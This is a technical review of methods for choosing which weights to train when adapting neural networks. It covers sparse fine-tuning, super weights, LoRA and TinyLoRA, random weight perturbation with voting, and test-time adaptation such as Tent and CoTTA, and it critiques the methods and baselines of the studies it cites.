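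Choudhary, Sulaiman and colleagues (2025), in *GaLLoP*, combine small size with a large gradient. Their score for weight i is

sᵢ = |gᵢ| / (|θᵢ| + ε),

where gᵢ is the weight's average gradient on the new task, θᵢ is its pretrained value and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the fifth column of the six-weight table. Pruning scores such as Molchanov and colleagues' multiply the same two quantities, so a large weight scores high for pruning purposes and low for training.

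Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma 2B separately on each of eight common-sense datasets, then tested each resulting model on all eight. They trained 0.24 to 1.85% of LLaMA's weights and 0.37 to 2.86% of Gemma's. The most informative comparison is between GaLLoP and SAFT, which selects weights by gradient alone, because both methods used the same learning rate and trained the same number of weights. GaLLoP was about 10 points more accurate on average, both on the dataset used for training and on the other seven. The gap narrowed when the share of trained weights was largest. When the training dataset was BoolQ, models trained with SAFT usually did better on the other seven.

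Dividing by weight size therefore seems to help at that learning rate. The comparison with full fine-tuning is less convincing because full fine-tuning failed completely on LLaMA-3-8B in these experiments, and some of the resulting models gave empty answers. Liu and colleagues got 86.6% from full fine-tuning of the same model on a combined version of the datasets. Choudhary and colleagues also used the test questions to choose which of three training epochs to keep, which inflates every method's scores on the training dataset.

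GaLLoP deliberately trains small weights, which tend to have the largest relative changes. Ye and colleagues found that undoing the largest relative changes often improves a fine-tuned model, but this doesn't contradict GaLLoP's approach, because they undid changes after training every weight. The same changes might have been useful if the other weights had stayed frozen.

### Comparisons of equal size

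A fair test of these rules must train the same number of weights on the same data, tune the learning rate for each rule, and include weights chosen at random. *NeuroAda* reports such a test on LLaMA-7B. For each neuron, the researchers trained the largest incoming weights, the smallest, those with the largest gradients, or a random selection. They varied the number of trained weights from 1 to 500 per neuron and searched for a suitable learning rate each time.

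The rules for choosing which weights to change differed little in accuracy. Averaged over all the sizes, every rule scored between 77.7% and 79.2% on common-sense questions and between 35.9% and 36.5% on school mathematics. Choosing the largest weights gave the best accuracy most often, but only by a little. Including more neurons consistently improved the results. For learning a new task, changing some weights in every neuron seems to matter more than which of a neuron's weights are changed.

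This test did not measure forgetting, and the studies that measured it did not include a random subset of equal size. The table compares what each study tested.

| Study | Weights trained | Share of the model | Rules compared at equal size | Forgetting measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Largest after rebuilding the matrix | 5% | Several other rules | Yes |
| *NeuroAda* | Largest of each neuron | 0.02–10% | Smallest, largest gradient, random | No |
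| Zhou and colleagues | Smallest | Varies during training | Largest gradient | Yes |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Large gradient and small size | 0.24–2.86% | Largest gradient | Yes |

Opposite rules for choosing which weights to train both seem to reduce forgetting. Liu and colleagues report that LIFT kept up to 20% more of the model's earlier knowledge than full fine-tuning or LoRA, although it trained the most sensitive weights and changed the weight matrices more than either. Choudhary and colleagues report no forgetting with GaLLoP. A likely reason is that both methods freeze at least 95% of the model. If so, training a random 5% of the weights might reduce forgetting as much.

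GaLLoP's result also depends on how Choudhary and colleagues measured forgetting. They compared accuracy on the seven other datasets before and after training, and counted any improvement as zero forgetting. The original Gemma 2B scored only 3 to 4%, mostly because it did not answer in the required format, so its accuracy could hardly fall. The result for LLaMA-3-8B is more meaningful, since that model could already answer many of the questions, but its score still depends on format as well as knowledge. A model trained to write "option1" gets no credit on a test that requires "answer1", even if it picks the right option.

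### What happens when only the largest weights are trained

Super weights are an extreme test case because a model depends so heavily on them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* first repeats the removal experiment on five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues published.

| Model | Super weights removed | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy (science questions) |
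|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Most questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy because the test only required ranking given answers, but its perplexity shows that it could no longer write normal text.

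In five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of Llama 3.2, the researchers deleted the two largest weights instead. Accuracy on the science questions changed by less than half a point. They conclude that some language models do not collapse when they lose their super weights, but they may have deleted the wrong weights, because size alone does not identify super weights. To check, they would need to look for the unusually large internal values that Yu and colleagues used to identify them.

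The researchers next froze everything except the largest weights and trained those on 2,251 science questions. They also trained the largest weights together with their immediate neighbours in the matrix. For comparison, they trained random weights and LoRA adapters in the feed-forward output matrices, where most known super weights are.

| What they trained | Trainable numbers | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
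|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% | 73.3% |
| Largest weights | 100 | 25.3% | 26.3% |
| Largest weights | 4,096 | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Largest weights | 8,192 | about 25% | about 25% |
| Largest weights and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| Random weights in the feed-forward output matrices | 4,096 | 64.2% | – |
| LoRA in the same matrices | 1.31 million | 68.8% | – |
| LoRA in the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.9% | 77.3% |

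Training the largest weights reduced both models to chance accuracy, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved OLMo-1B by 3.5 points. A weight whose removal does a lot of damage is therefore not necessarily a good one to train. On a second test, WinoGrande, no method improved OLMo-1B, and training the 1,000 largest weights again reduced it to about chance, from 61.6% to 50.7%.

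The study uses the term "super weights" for the 100 to 8,192 weights trained, but Yu and colleagues identified only two super weights in OLMo-1B, so nearly all the trained weights are merely large. Those two super weights could have caused all the damage. Training the largest weights without them would test this.

The random comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it is a single run on one model and all its weights were in the feed-forward output matrices, which contain only 52% of the 100 largest weights. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain. In ten repeated runs, LoRA in the attention matrices averaged 62.9% on OLMo-1B, below the single random-weight run, and 66.1% on OLMo-7B, below the untrained model. The paper does not explain why these averages are so far below the single runs. These problems do not change the main result, a drop of about 35 points.

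### Why did training the largest weights fail?

One of the researchers' explanations is that isolated changes break the relationships between a weight and the others in its row and column. But training the random weights worked, even though they were just as isolated.

They also suggest that the trained weights memorised the examples, since the training loss fell while perplexity on other text rose enormously. But a hundred weights can't have memorised all the answers, because at 32 bits each they hold at most 3,200 bits, and recording 2,251 choices among four options takes about 4,500. The loss could have fallen for a simpler reason, such as the model learning which words are common in the training examples.

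A third explanation is a feedback loop, in which a large weight produces a large output, which leads to a large gradient and an even larger update. However, with Adam a larger gradient does not by itself produce a larger step. Elsewhere the paper argues the opposite, that the optimiser makes smaller updates to super weights because the loss curves more steeply there. That argument assumes the optimiser divides by curvature, which Adam does not.

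Curvature measurements don't support it well either. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, likely super weights were expected to have up to about 100 times the curvature of random weights from the same matrices. The average ratio was 2.5 and the median was 0.86, so more than half of the likely super weights had lower curvature than the random weights. A few had much higher curvature (up to 74.5 times), and these may be the real super weights.

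A learning rate that was too high for these weights would explain the failure more simply. The study reports only one learning rate, 0.0001. The trained weights changed by 8.2% on average, which is about 0.017 for a typical weight in this group. That change would have a modest effect if the weight multiplied an ordinary value, but a super weight multiplies a very large one. If that value is 50 times the usual size, as the study found in some layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing the weight by 0.017 affects the output as much as changing an ordinary weight by 0.85, and the neighbouring weights in OLMo-1B are only about 0.0035 in size.

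The loss also rose from 2 to 202 when the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B were trained along with their neighbours, which is a typical sign of steps that are too large. Repeating the experiments with a learning rate 50 or 100 times lower would test this explanation directly.

It would also help to reconcile the study with *NeuroAda*, in which training each neuron's largest weights worked well. *NeuroAda* tuned the learning rate for each rule and spread the trained weights over every neuron instead of taking the largest in the whole model. Its results show how much tuning can matter. For its main experiments, it chose learning rates on LLaMA-7B and reused them for other models. On LLaMA-3-8B, training 20 weights per neuron instead of one lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 63.7% to 47.8%, perhaps because the reused rate was too high.

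The researchers also looked for crucial positions in LoRA's own updates. When they froze the 1,000 positions that had changed most and trained again, OLMo-1B's accuracy was almost the same (62.8%, compared with 62.7%). A weight can therefore change a lot during training without being necessary for it. In another experiment, they froze the parts of LoRA whose row and column numbers matched those of super weights in a different matrix. The predictions were identical to those of ordinary LoRA in 18 of 20 runs. Freezing nearly 7% of the trained numbers, as they did in OLMo-1B, would normally change at least a few of 2,376 answers, so the freezing may not have taken effect.

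### When steps are too small

Choudhary and colleagues also tried training only the largest weights, which failed in a different way. Gemma 2B's accuracy stayed at 3–4%, the same as before training. Training its smallest weights raised accuracy to 50–70% on the dataset used for training and 30–40% on the others.

Since the original model scored so low, this result could mean either that the largest weights barely moved or that they moved so much that they broke the model. The first seems more likely, because the usual learning rate in these experiments was 0.00002, a fifth of the rate that ruined OLMo and a third of the lowest rate in NeuroAda's test of the different rules.

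Rounding could have cancelled updates to the larger weights. In bfloat16, a step of 0.00002 is too small to change a weight near 0.1 but large enough to change one near 0.001, so small weights would change more. Choudhary and colleagues used bfloat16 in a mixed-precision setup, which often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so rounding may not be the cause here.

NeuroAda avoids the problem by training a separate number that starts at zero, where bfloat16 can represent very small changes. This may be why it scored higher on common-sense questions than training the same weights directly, by about 9 points when 6% of the model was trainable and about 14 points when 10% was. Both methods can represent the same final models, so the gap must come from the training process.

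Training large weights may therefore work only within a limited range of learning rates. If the steps are too small, rounding can erase them, and if they are too large, changes to weights attached to large internal values damage the model. A comparison that uses one learning rate for every rule can make large weights look useless even if they would train well at another rate.

### Restricting reinforcement learning to chosen weights

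RL normally uses even smaller steps. Zhu and colleagues tested which weights it needs by training a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with different parts frozen. They used five masks, all calculated from the original model:

- the 50% of weights with the highest principal-weight scores;
- the other 50%;
- the smallest weights;
- every weight that is small or not principal, about 70% of the model;
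- a random selection with as many weights in each layer as the previous mask.

They tracked training by measuring how far the model's output probabilities had moved from those of the original. Training only principal weights moved the probabilities most slowly and reduced accuracy. The 70% mask followed full training most closely and reached similar accuracy. The number of weights trained does not alone explain this, since the random mask trained just as many and followed full training less closely.

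Liu and colleagues found that principal weights were the best ones to train with SFT, which seems to be the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found for RL using the same definition. However, the studies differ in more than the training signal. Liu and colleagues' method, LIFT, trains 5% of the weights and updates its selection, while Zhu and colleagues trained a fixed 50%. Zhu and colleagues also usually used a learning rate of 0.000001 for RL, so rounding could have hidden many of the changes to large weights when the model produced its answers.

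Higher learning rates did not fix training on principal components, however. Zhu and colleagues used RL on mathematics problems to compare ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a version that starts from the largest singular components of each matrix. They tried three learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001. PiSSA had no clear advantage at any of them, and at the higher rates it often collapsed earlier than LoRA. This suggests that the principal components are sensitive and that rounding is not the whole explanation. The evidence about individual principal weights is indirect, because PiSSA trains patterns spread over a whole matrix.

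The difference between the SFT and RL results could come from the training signal, the learning rate or both. Training one model with each method, using the same masks and tuning the learning rate for each mask, would show whether the signal reverses the ranking.

### Choosing weights for learning or for retention

The right choice depends on how much the model has to change. RL on a model's own answers usually needs only small adjustments, and updating just the small or non-principal weights can work almost as well as updating the whole model. SFT on unfamiliar answers often needs larger changes, and LIFT's results show that updating the principal weights can achieve them. *NeuroAda* found that, with a tuned learning rate and every neuron included, choosing weights at random worked about as well as the other selection methods. An importance score is therefore worth computing only if it beats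 random selection with a tuned learning rate.

When the aim is instead to retain existing answers, weight size is only a rough guide to which weights to change. In the six-weight network, the best weight to change was the one with a large effect on the new example and a small effect on the old one. Finding it requires measuring sensitivity on both the new data and the data whose answers should stay the same.

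LIFT, NeuroAda, NanoAdam and GaLLoP choose weights without measuring how important each one is to old knowledge. GaLLoP comes closest, because it uses a weight's size as a substitute for that importance. Wan and Zhao's method uses general text to decide which weights to freeze, but it then trains all the others, whether or not they help with the new task.

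## How few trainable numbers does adaptation need?

The methods in the previous section train some of a model's own weights and freeze the rest. An update can also have very few trainable numbers and still change every weight. Take a matrix of 16 weights and this fixed pattern:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
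| Row 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose training can choose only one number, v, and adds v times the pattern to the matrix. If v is 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1, the second falls by 0.1, the third rises by 0.2, and so on through all 16. Training therefore cannot adjust the weights independently. For example, it cannot raise the first weight without lowering the second by the same amount.

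The pattern is the column (1, 2, −1, 1) multiplied by the row (1, −1, 2, 1). Training could also choose those eight numbers, which gives it more freedom:

| What training adjusts | Trainable numbers | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1 | 1 |
| The four diagonal weights | 4 | 4 |
| The multiplier of a fixed pattern | 1 | 16 |
| A column and a row, multiplied together | 8 | 16 |
| Every weight | 16 | 16 |

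The reverse also happens. Reinforcement learning often trains every weight but leaves most of the stored values unchanged.

### Intrinsic dimension

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, tested how few numbers a network needs when the patterns are random and cover the whole network. They write the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights, z is a short list of trainable numbers and P is a fixed random table. Each column of P is a pattern with one entry per weight, and z sets how much of each pattern to add. Training starts with z at zero. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z that lets the network reach a chosen level of performance.

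A simple example has 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. Suppose training can change these numbers only by adding fixed random patterns in adjustable amounts. Ten patterns are almost certain to be enough, because they give ten equations with ten unknowns, and nine are almost certain to fail. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, which equals the 1,000 numbers minus the 990 dimensions of the set of solutions. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) builds a general definition on this subtraction.

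A network with 199,210 weights that reads handwritten digits reached 90% of the performance of normal training with 750 trainable numbers. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. When Li and colleagues required performance equal to normal training instead of 90% of it, the intrinsic dimension varied widely and could be nearly as high as the number of weights.

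*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained models. RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, needed 207 trainable numbers to reach 90% of full fine-tuning performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 on a similar task with about 100 times as many training examples.

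The intrinsic dimension of several tasks fell steadily as Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller version of RoBERTa. Larger published models also tended to need fewer trainable numbers, but they differed in their training too.

### LoRA

Random patterns over a whole network are unwieldy. Storing 1,000 of them for RoBERTa-Large would take 1.42 terabytes, so Aghajanyan and colleagues had to use patterns that a computer can generate quickly. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead train the patterns, one matrix at a time:

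W′ = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The method trains r(d + k) numbers, which is fewer than the dk in W because the rank r is small. A square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows has 151 million weights. LoRA with a rank of 4 trains 98,304 numbers for it, or 0.065% as many. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model starts out unchanged. After training, engineers can add BA to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

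LoRA can change every entry of the matrices it adapts. On RoBERTa-Large, Hu and colleagues trained 0.8 million numbers and got an average score of 89.0 on eight language tests, compared with 88.9 for full fine-tuning.

On MRPC, both methods scored 90.9%. If full fine-tuning did about as well in Aghajanyan and colleagues' experiments, their target of 90% of its performance was a score of about 82%. Roughly two thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" would score about 67%. Training 207 numbers would therefore have achieved closer to 60% of full fine-tuning's improvement over always answering "yes".

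### Thirteen numbers

Even with a rank of 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduce this with a method called TinyLoRA:

1. Split each weight matrix W into its singular components and keep the two largest. Together they equal UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the columns and rows and Σ holds the singular values.
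2. Draw one or more random 2 × 2 tables, P₁ to Pᵤ, and keep them fixed.
3. Multiply each table by a trainable number and add the results, which gives R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ.
4. Add UΣRVᵀ to W.
5. Use the same trainable numbers for many matrices.

The last step is to share trainable numbers between matrices. A model with 80 layers and seven matrices per layer would need 560 trainable numbers if each matrix had its own, but if all the matrices share one, that single number can adjust the whole model.

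Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Trainable numbers | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

They also trained the model with RL on harder problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics questions, four of which appear here.

| Trainable numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | AMC23 | Average of all six |
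|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the average gain from training every weight. However, the untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in the first table and 88.2% in the second. Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows of the second table from another study, which may have used different prompts or marking. Training 13 numbers improves the GSM8K score by 15 points over the first baseline but only 3.6 over the second, so much of the 15-point gain could come from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

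Morris and colleagues suggest that RL needs fewer numbers because its training signal is simpler. SFT trains a model to reproduce every word of an example answer, including details that don't affect whether the answer is right. RL with right-or-wrong scoring gives at most one bit of information per attempt. Their experiment does not isolate this cause, because the SFT answers did not come from the model. Running SFT on the model's own correct answers would be a fairer comparison.

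### Abilities the model already has

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, or less than 0.03 bits for each of the 7,500 training problems. That is too few to store the solutions or a new method of doing arithmetic. The random tables contain no information about the task, so the ability to solve the problems must come almost entirely from the pretrained weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changes the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer, which gives the model more text in which to work through the problem.

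The number depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trainable numbers to nearly match full fine-tuning.

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) adapts models without changing any weights. The method adds a trained list of numbers to the model's running values after each layer. This list is the same for every input, so any difference between the model's answers to two questions has to come from how the frozen weights process them. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% without adaptation. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method trains about 40,000 numbers, while LoRA trains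 9.2 million.

The constant addition depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Gröger and colleagues tried to make early versions of OLMo-2-7B write in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with at least 40 scripts and the constant addition with only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the constant addition succeeded with 38 to 41.

But success with a constant addition does not prove that an ability was already there. The method also learned an arbitrary table of word pairs as well as LoRA did, and pretraining could not have supplied that table. TinyLoRA is stronger evidence that an ability was already there, because its thirteen trainable numbers can hold almost no new information, while the forty thousand in a constant addition can hold some.

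### Searching instead of training

So few numbers can be tuned without gradients. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) replaced RL with Bayesian optimisation. They tried a setting of the TinyLoRA numbers, counted how many of 256 problems the model solved, and fitted a statistical model to predict the scores of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. They used both to choose the next setting, then repeated the process.

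The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction training, on MATH500.

| Trainable numbers | RL | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 10.3 |

The search used about 30% as much computation as RL because it never calculates a gradient. Its advantage over RL on this model disappeared at eight trainable numbers, and with 256 it did worse.

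These results also limit how far the claim about 13 numbers extends. RL with ordinary LoRA, which trained 81 million numbers, raised the same model's accuracy by 28.5 points. Training four numbers achieved at most about a third of that gain. On Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training up to four numbers with RL raised accuracy by at most 1.9 points.

Kulkarni and colleagues found little gain at any size for the Instruct version that Morris and colleagues used. Even LoRA added only 2.9 points on MATH500, whereas full training appears to add 13.6 in Morris and colleagues' table. Kulkarni and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens instead of 3,072, which would hide gains from longer reasoning, but the gap between 2.9 and 13.6 points is another reason to doubt the baselines in that table.

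### Random changes to every weight

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used neither gradients nor a guided search. Their method, RandOpt, has four steps:

1. Add a small random number to every weight of a pretrained model.
2. Repeat this up to 5,000 times, starting from the original model each time.
3. Test every version on a small set of problems and keep the best, usually 50.
4. Give each new problem to all 50 and take the most common answer.

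The random changes typically have a size of about 0.001 per weight. For 7 billion weights, the total size is about 84 (0.001 × √7,000,000,000). The updates measured in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* averaged about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT. Evidently, a large model's weights can change a lot in most directions without breaking the model.

Many of these random versions beat the original on some task, and the share that did rose with model size between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. With 50 votes, RandOpt matched or beat two standard RL methods and an evolutionary method in most comparisons with equal training computation. RandOpt did not work on models without pretraining. Gan and Isola describe the pretrained weights as surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists.

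The comparison with RL is uneven, because the RL models gave one answer and RandOpt combined 50. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 58.8% to 76.4% with 50 versions but only to 67.9% with the single best one, so voting provided about half the gain. Some of the rest came from formatting. In Gan and Isola's breakdown for the 3-billion-weight version, 19.0 points of the gain came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong.

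### Random changes to the output alone

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (October 2026) reproduced these gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then got similar ones from a completely frozen model. For each version, they drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's score whenever the model chose the next token. One version might slightly favour "so" over "therefore" in every answer. The selection and voting stayed the same.

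The table gives accuracy in per cent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The fourth column shows the result of a vote among 50 answers sampled at random from the original model, with no selection.

| Task | Original model | Random changes to all weights | Sampling and voting | Random changes to output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.9 |
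| MATH500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 81.3 |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 52.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| ROCStories (story endings) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 42.7 |

The weight changes had 5,000 attempts here, and the output changes had only 1,000. When both had the same number of attempts, 22 of 28 comparisons across several models showed no significant difference. The output changes did better in three comparisons, all on reasoning tasks, and worse in the other three, all on other kinds of task.

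Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from varied answers, selection and voting, and don't require specialists near the pretrained weights. For this strong model, sampling and voting alone give most of the improvement. Selection matters more in weaker models, because their sampled answers are wrong too often for voting to help. The largest language model they tested had 7 billion weights, so larger models could behave differently.

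Single models can also improve without voting, but less reliably. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) searched combinations of 64 random patterns covering every weight. With one answer per problem, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 61.5% to 67.8% on GSM8K. On MATH500 it fell from 41.0% to 40.4%, although the chosen versions had improved on the problems used for selection. Gröger and colleagues kept the 20 best of 300 random versions of each of their models, and on average only a fifth of those 20 beat the original on new GSM8K problems.

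### Why success does not locate an ability

Li and colleagues' example with ten sums shows why successfully training a chosen subset is little evidence of where a function lies. Training one number from each group, 1% of the total, is enough to meet all ten conditions, and there are 100¹⁰ ways to choose those ten numbers. Success with one of these sets therefore wouldn't show that the other 99% don't matter. Ten numbers from the same group would not be enough, because they could correct only one sum.

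Dufour and colleagues found something similar in a real model. They made random changes to one component of the first layer of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, then selected and voted as before. Whichever component they chose, the gain on Countdown was at least 85% of the gain from changing the whole model. Changing any other single layer also helped substantially. Any one of these experiments, taken alone, could suggest that the researchers had found the part responsible for the task.

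Different parts of one update can also be partly redundant. Gröger and colleagues split what LoRA adds to a model into a part that is constant across inputs and a part that varies with them. On their 17 tasks, each part on its own kept much of the gain: 85% for the constant part and 61% for the varying part. These add up to more than 100%, so the two parts must provide some of the same gain.

This makes it less surprising that LIFT and GaLLoP both work while selecting nearly opposite weights. Even if training one subset works better than training others of the same size, that doesn't show the subset is special unless the model also learns less when those weights are frozen and all the others can change.

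In Gan and Isola's experiments, the random weight changes that helped one task most tended to hurt others. Two updates that do equally well on a new task may therefore differ in how much they harm the model's performance on other tasks.

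## Which weights should change when a deployed model meets new kinds of data?

Fine-tuning needs example answers or scores, and a deployed model often gets neither. A car's camera may start sending images of fog or snow, and the model has to interpret each one immediately, with nobody to correct it. Test-time adaptation updates a model on such unlabelled inputs as they arrive. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), these methods change anything from a few normalisation layers or added matrices to every weight.

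*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) surveys the hardest version of this problem, in which the kind of data keeps changing and the model gets no signal of when. The model processes each batch once, usually with a single training step, and has no access to its original training data. Besides forgetting, the main danger is that errors build up, because the model learns from its own predictions and a wrong prediction can become a training target.

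### Tent and the normalisation layers

In 2020, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, in *Tent*, proposed training a classifier to be more confident. Their loss is the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. If a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.61. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.33. This helps if the first class is right, and makes the model more confidently wrong if it isn't. The method works when confident predictions are right often enough.

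Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. Each value x becomes

γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the average and spread of that feature, and γ and β are a trained scale and shift. Suppose a feature averaged 2 with a spread of 1 on the training images, but averages 5 with a spread of 2 in fog. With the old statistics, a value of 7 becomes 5, far outside the usual range. With statistics from the foggy batch it becomes 1. Tent recomputes μ and σ for every batch and then takes one training step on γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the weights.

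Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The unadapted classifier had an error rate of 40.8%. Updating the statistics alone reduced it to 17.3%, and also training the scales and shifts reduced it to 14.3%. Nearly nine tenths of the improvement came without training any weights.

Tent updates so few weights because the trained model is the only record of the original data, and changing all of it could destroy that record. In the paper's comparison, updating every weight never beat the unadapted model. On a larger shift, however, updating more weights helped. A model trained on computer-generated objects had an error of 56.1% on real photographs. Tent reduced this to 45.6%, and updating every layer except the final classifier reduced it to 39.6%.

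### Is it safer to change only a few weights?

Those experiments adapted to each corruption separately. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) presented all 15 in a row without resetting the model. On CIFAR100-C, which has 100 classes, Tent's error was 37.2% on the first corruption and 90.4% on the last. Its average error was 60.9%, worse than the unadapted model's 46.4%, although Tent had trained less than 1% of the weights.

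A low entropy does not guarantee good predictions. A model that gives the same answer to every image with complete confidence has an entropy of zero and, with 100 equally common classes, an error of 99%. Changing a few scales and shifts is enough to move a model a long way towards this, because they affect every value that passes through their layers.

Wang, Fink and colleagues' own method, CoTTA, lets every weight change. It keeps two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, and repeats four steps:

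1. The teacher predicts the classes of the new images. If the original model is unsure about an image, the teacher's predictions for 32 altered copies of it are averaged.
2. The student takes a training step towards the teacher's predictions.
3. The teacher moves slightly towards the student, by θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ, where θ′ is a teacher weight and θ is the matching student weight. With the usual α of 0.999, this closes 0.1% of the gap.
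4. Each student weight has a 1% chance of returning to its original value.

So a student weight returns to its original value once every 100 steps on average. With 10,000 images per corruption and batches of 200, that is once every two corruptions.

The next table gives the average error, in per cent, over the whole sequence. *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues, 2024) provides the figures for training all weights on pseudo-labels, which treat the model's most probable class as the right answer. The figures for SAR come from Tian and Lyu. SAR skips unreliable images and restores the model if training starts to collapse. The remaining figures come from Wang, Fink and colleagues.

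| Method | Weights trained | Safeguards | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | – | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| New statistics only | None | – | 20.4 | 35.4 |
| Pseudo-labels | Scales and shifts | None | 19.8 | 46.2 |
| Tent | Scales and shifts | None | 20.7 | 60.9 |
| SAR | Scales and shifts | Filtering, recovery | 20.3 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-labels | All | None | 88.7 | 98.6 |
| CoTTA | All | Teacher, averaging, resets | 16.2 | 32.5 |

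Training fewer weights seems to limit the damage when a method has no safeguards. With pseudo-labels, training all the weights produced errors close to those of a model that gives every image the same answer (90% and 99%), while training only the scales and shifts did not. The two groups may have used different settings, so the size of this gap is uncertain. But training few weights is not enough to prevent damage. Tent and SAR train the same kind of weights, and on CIFAR100-C only Tent became worse than no adaptation. CoTTA stayed stable even though it trains all the weights.

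Each of CoTTA's safeguards lowered its error on CIFAR10-C. The error was 18.3% with the teacher alone, 17.4% with averaging over altered copies added, and 16.2% with the resets also added. CoTTA chooses which weights to reset at random, so it preserves old knowledge without measuring which weights hold it.

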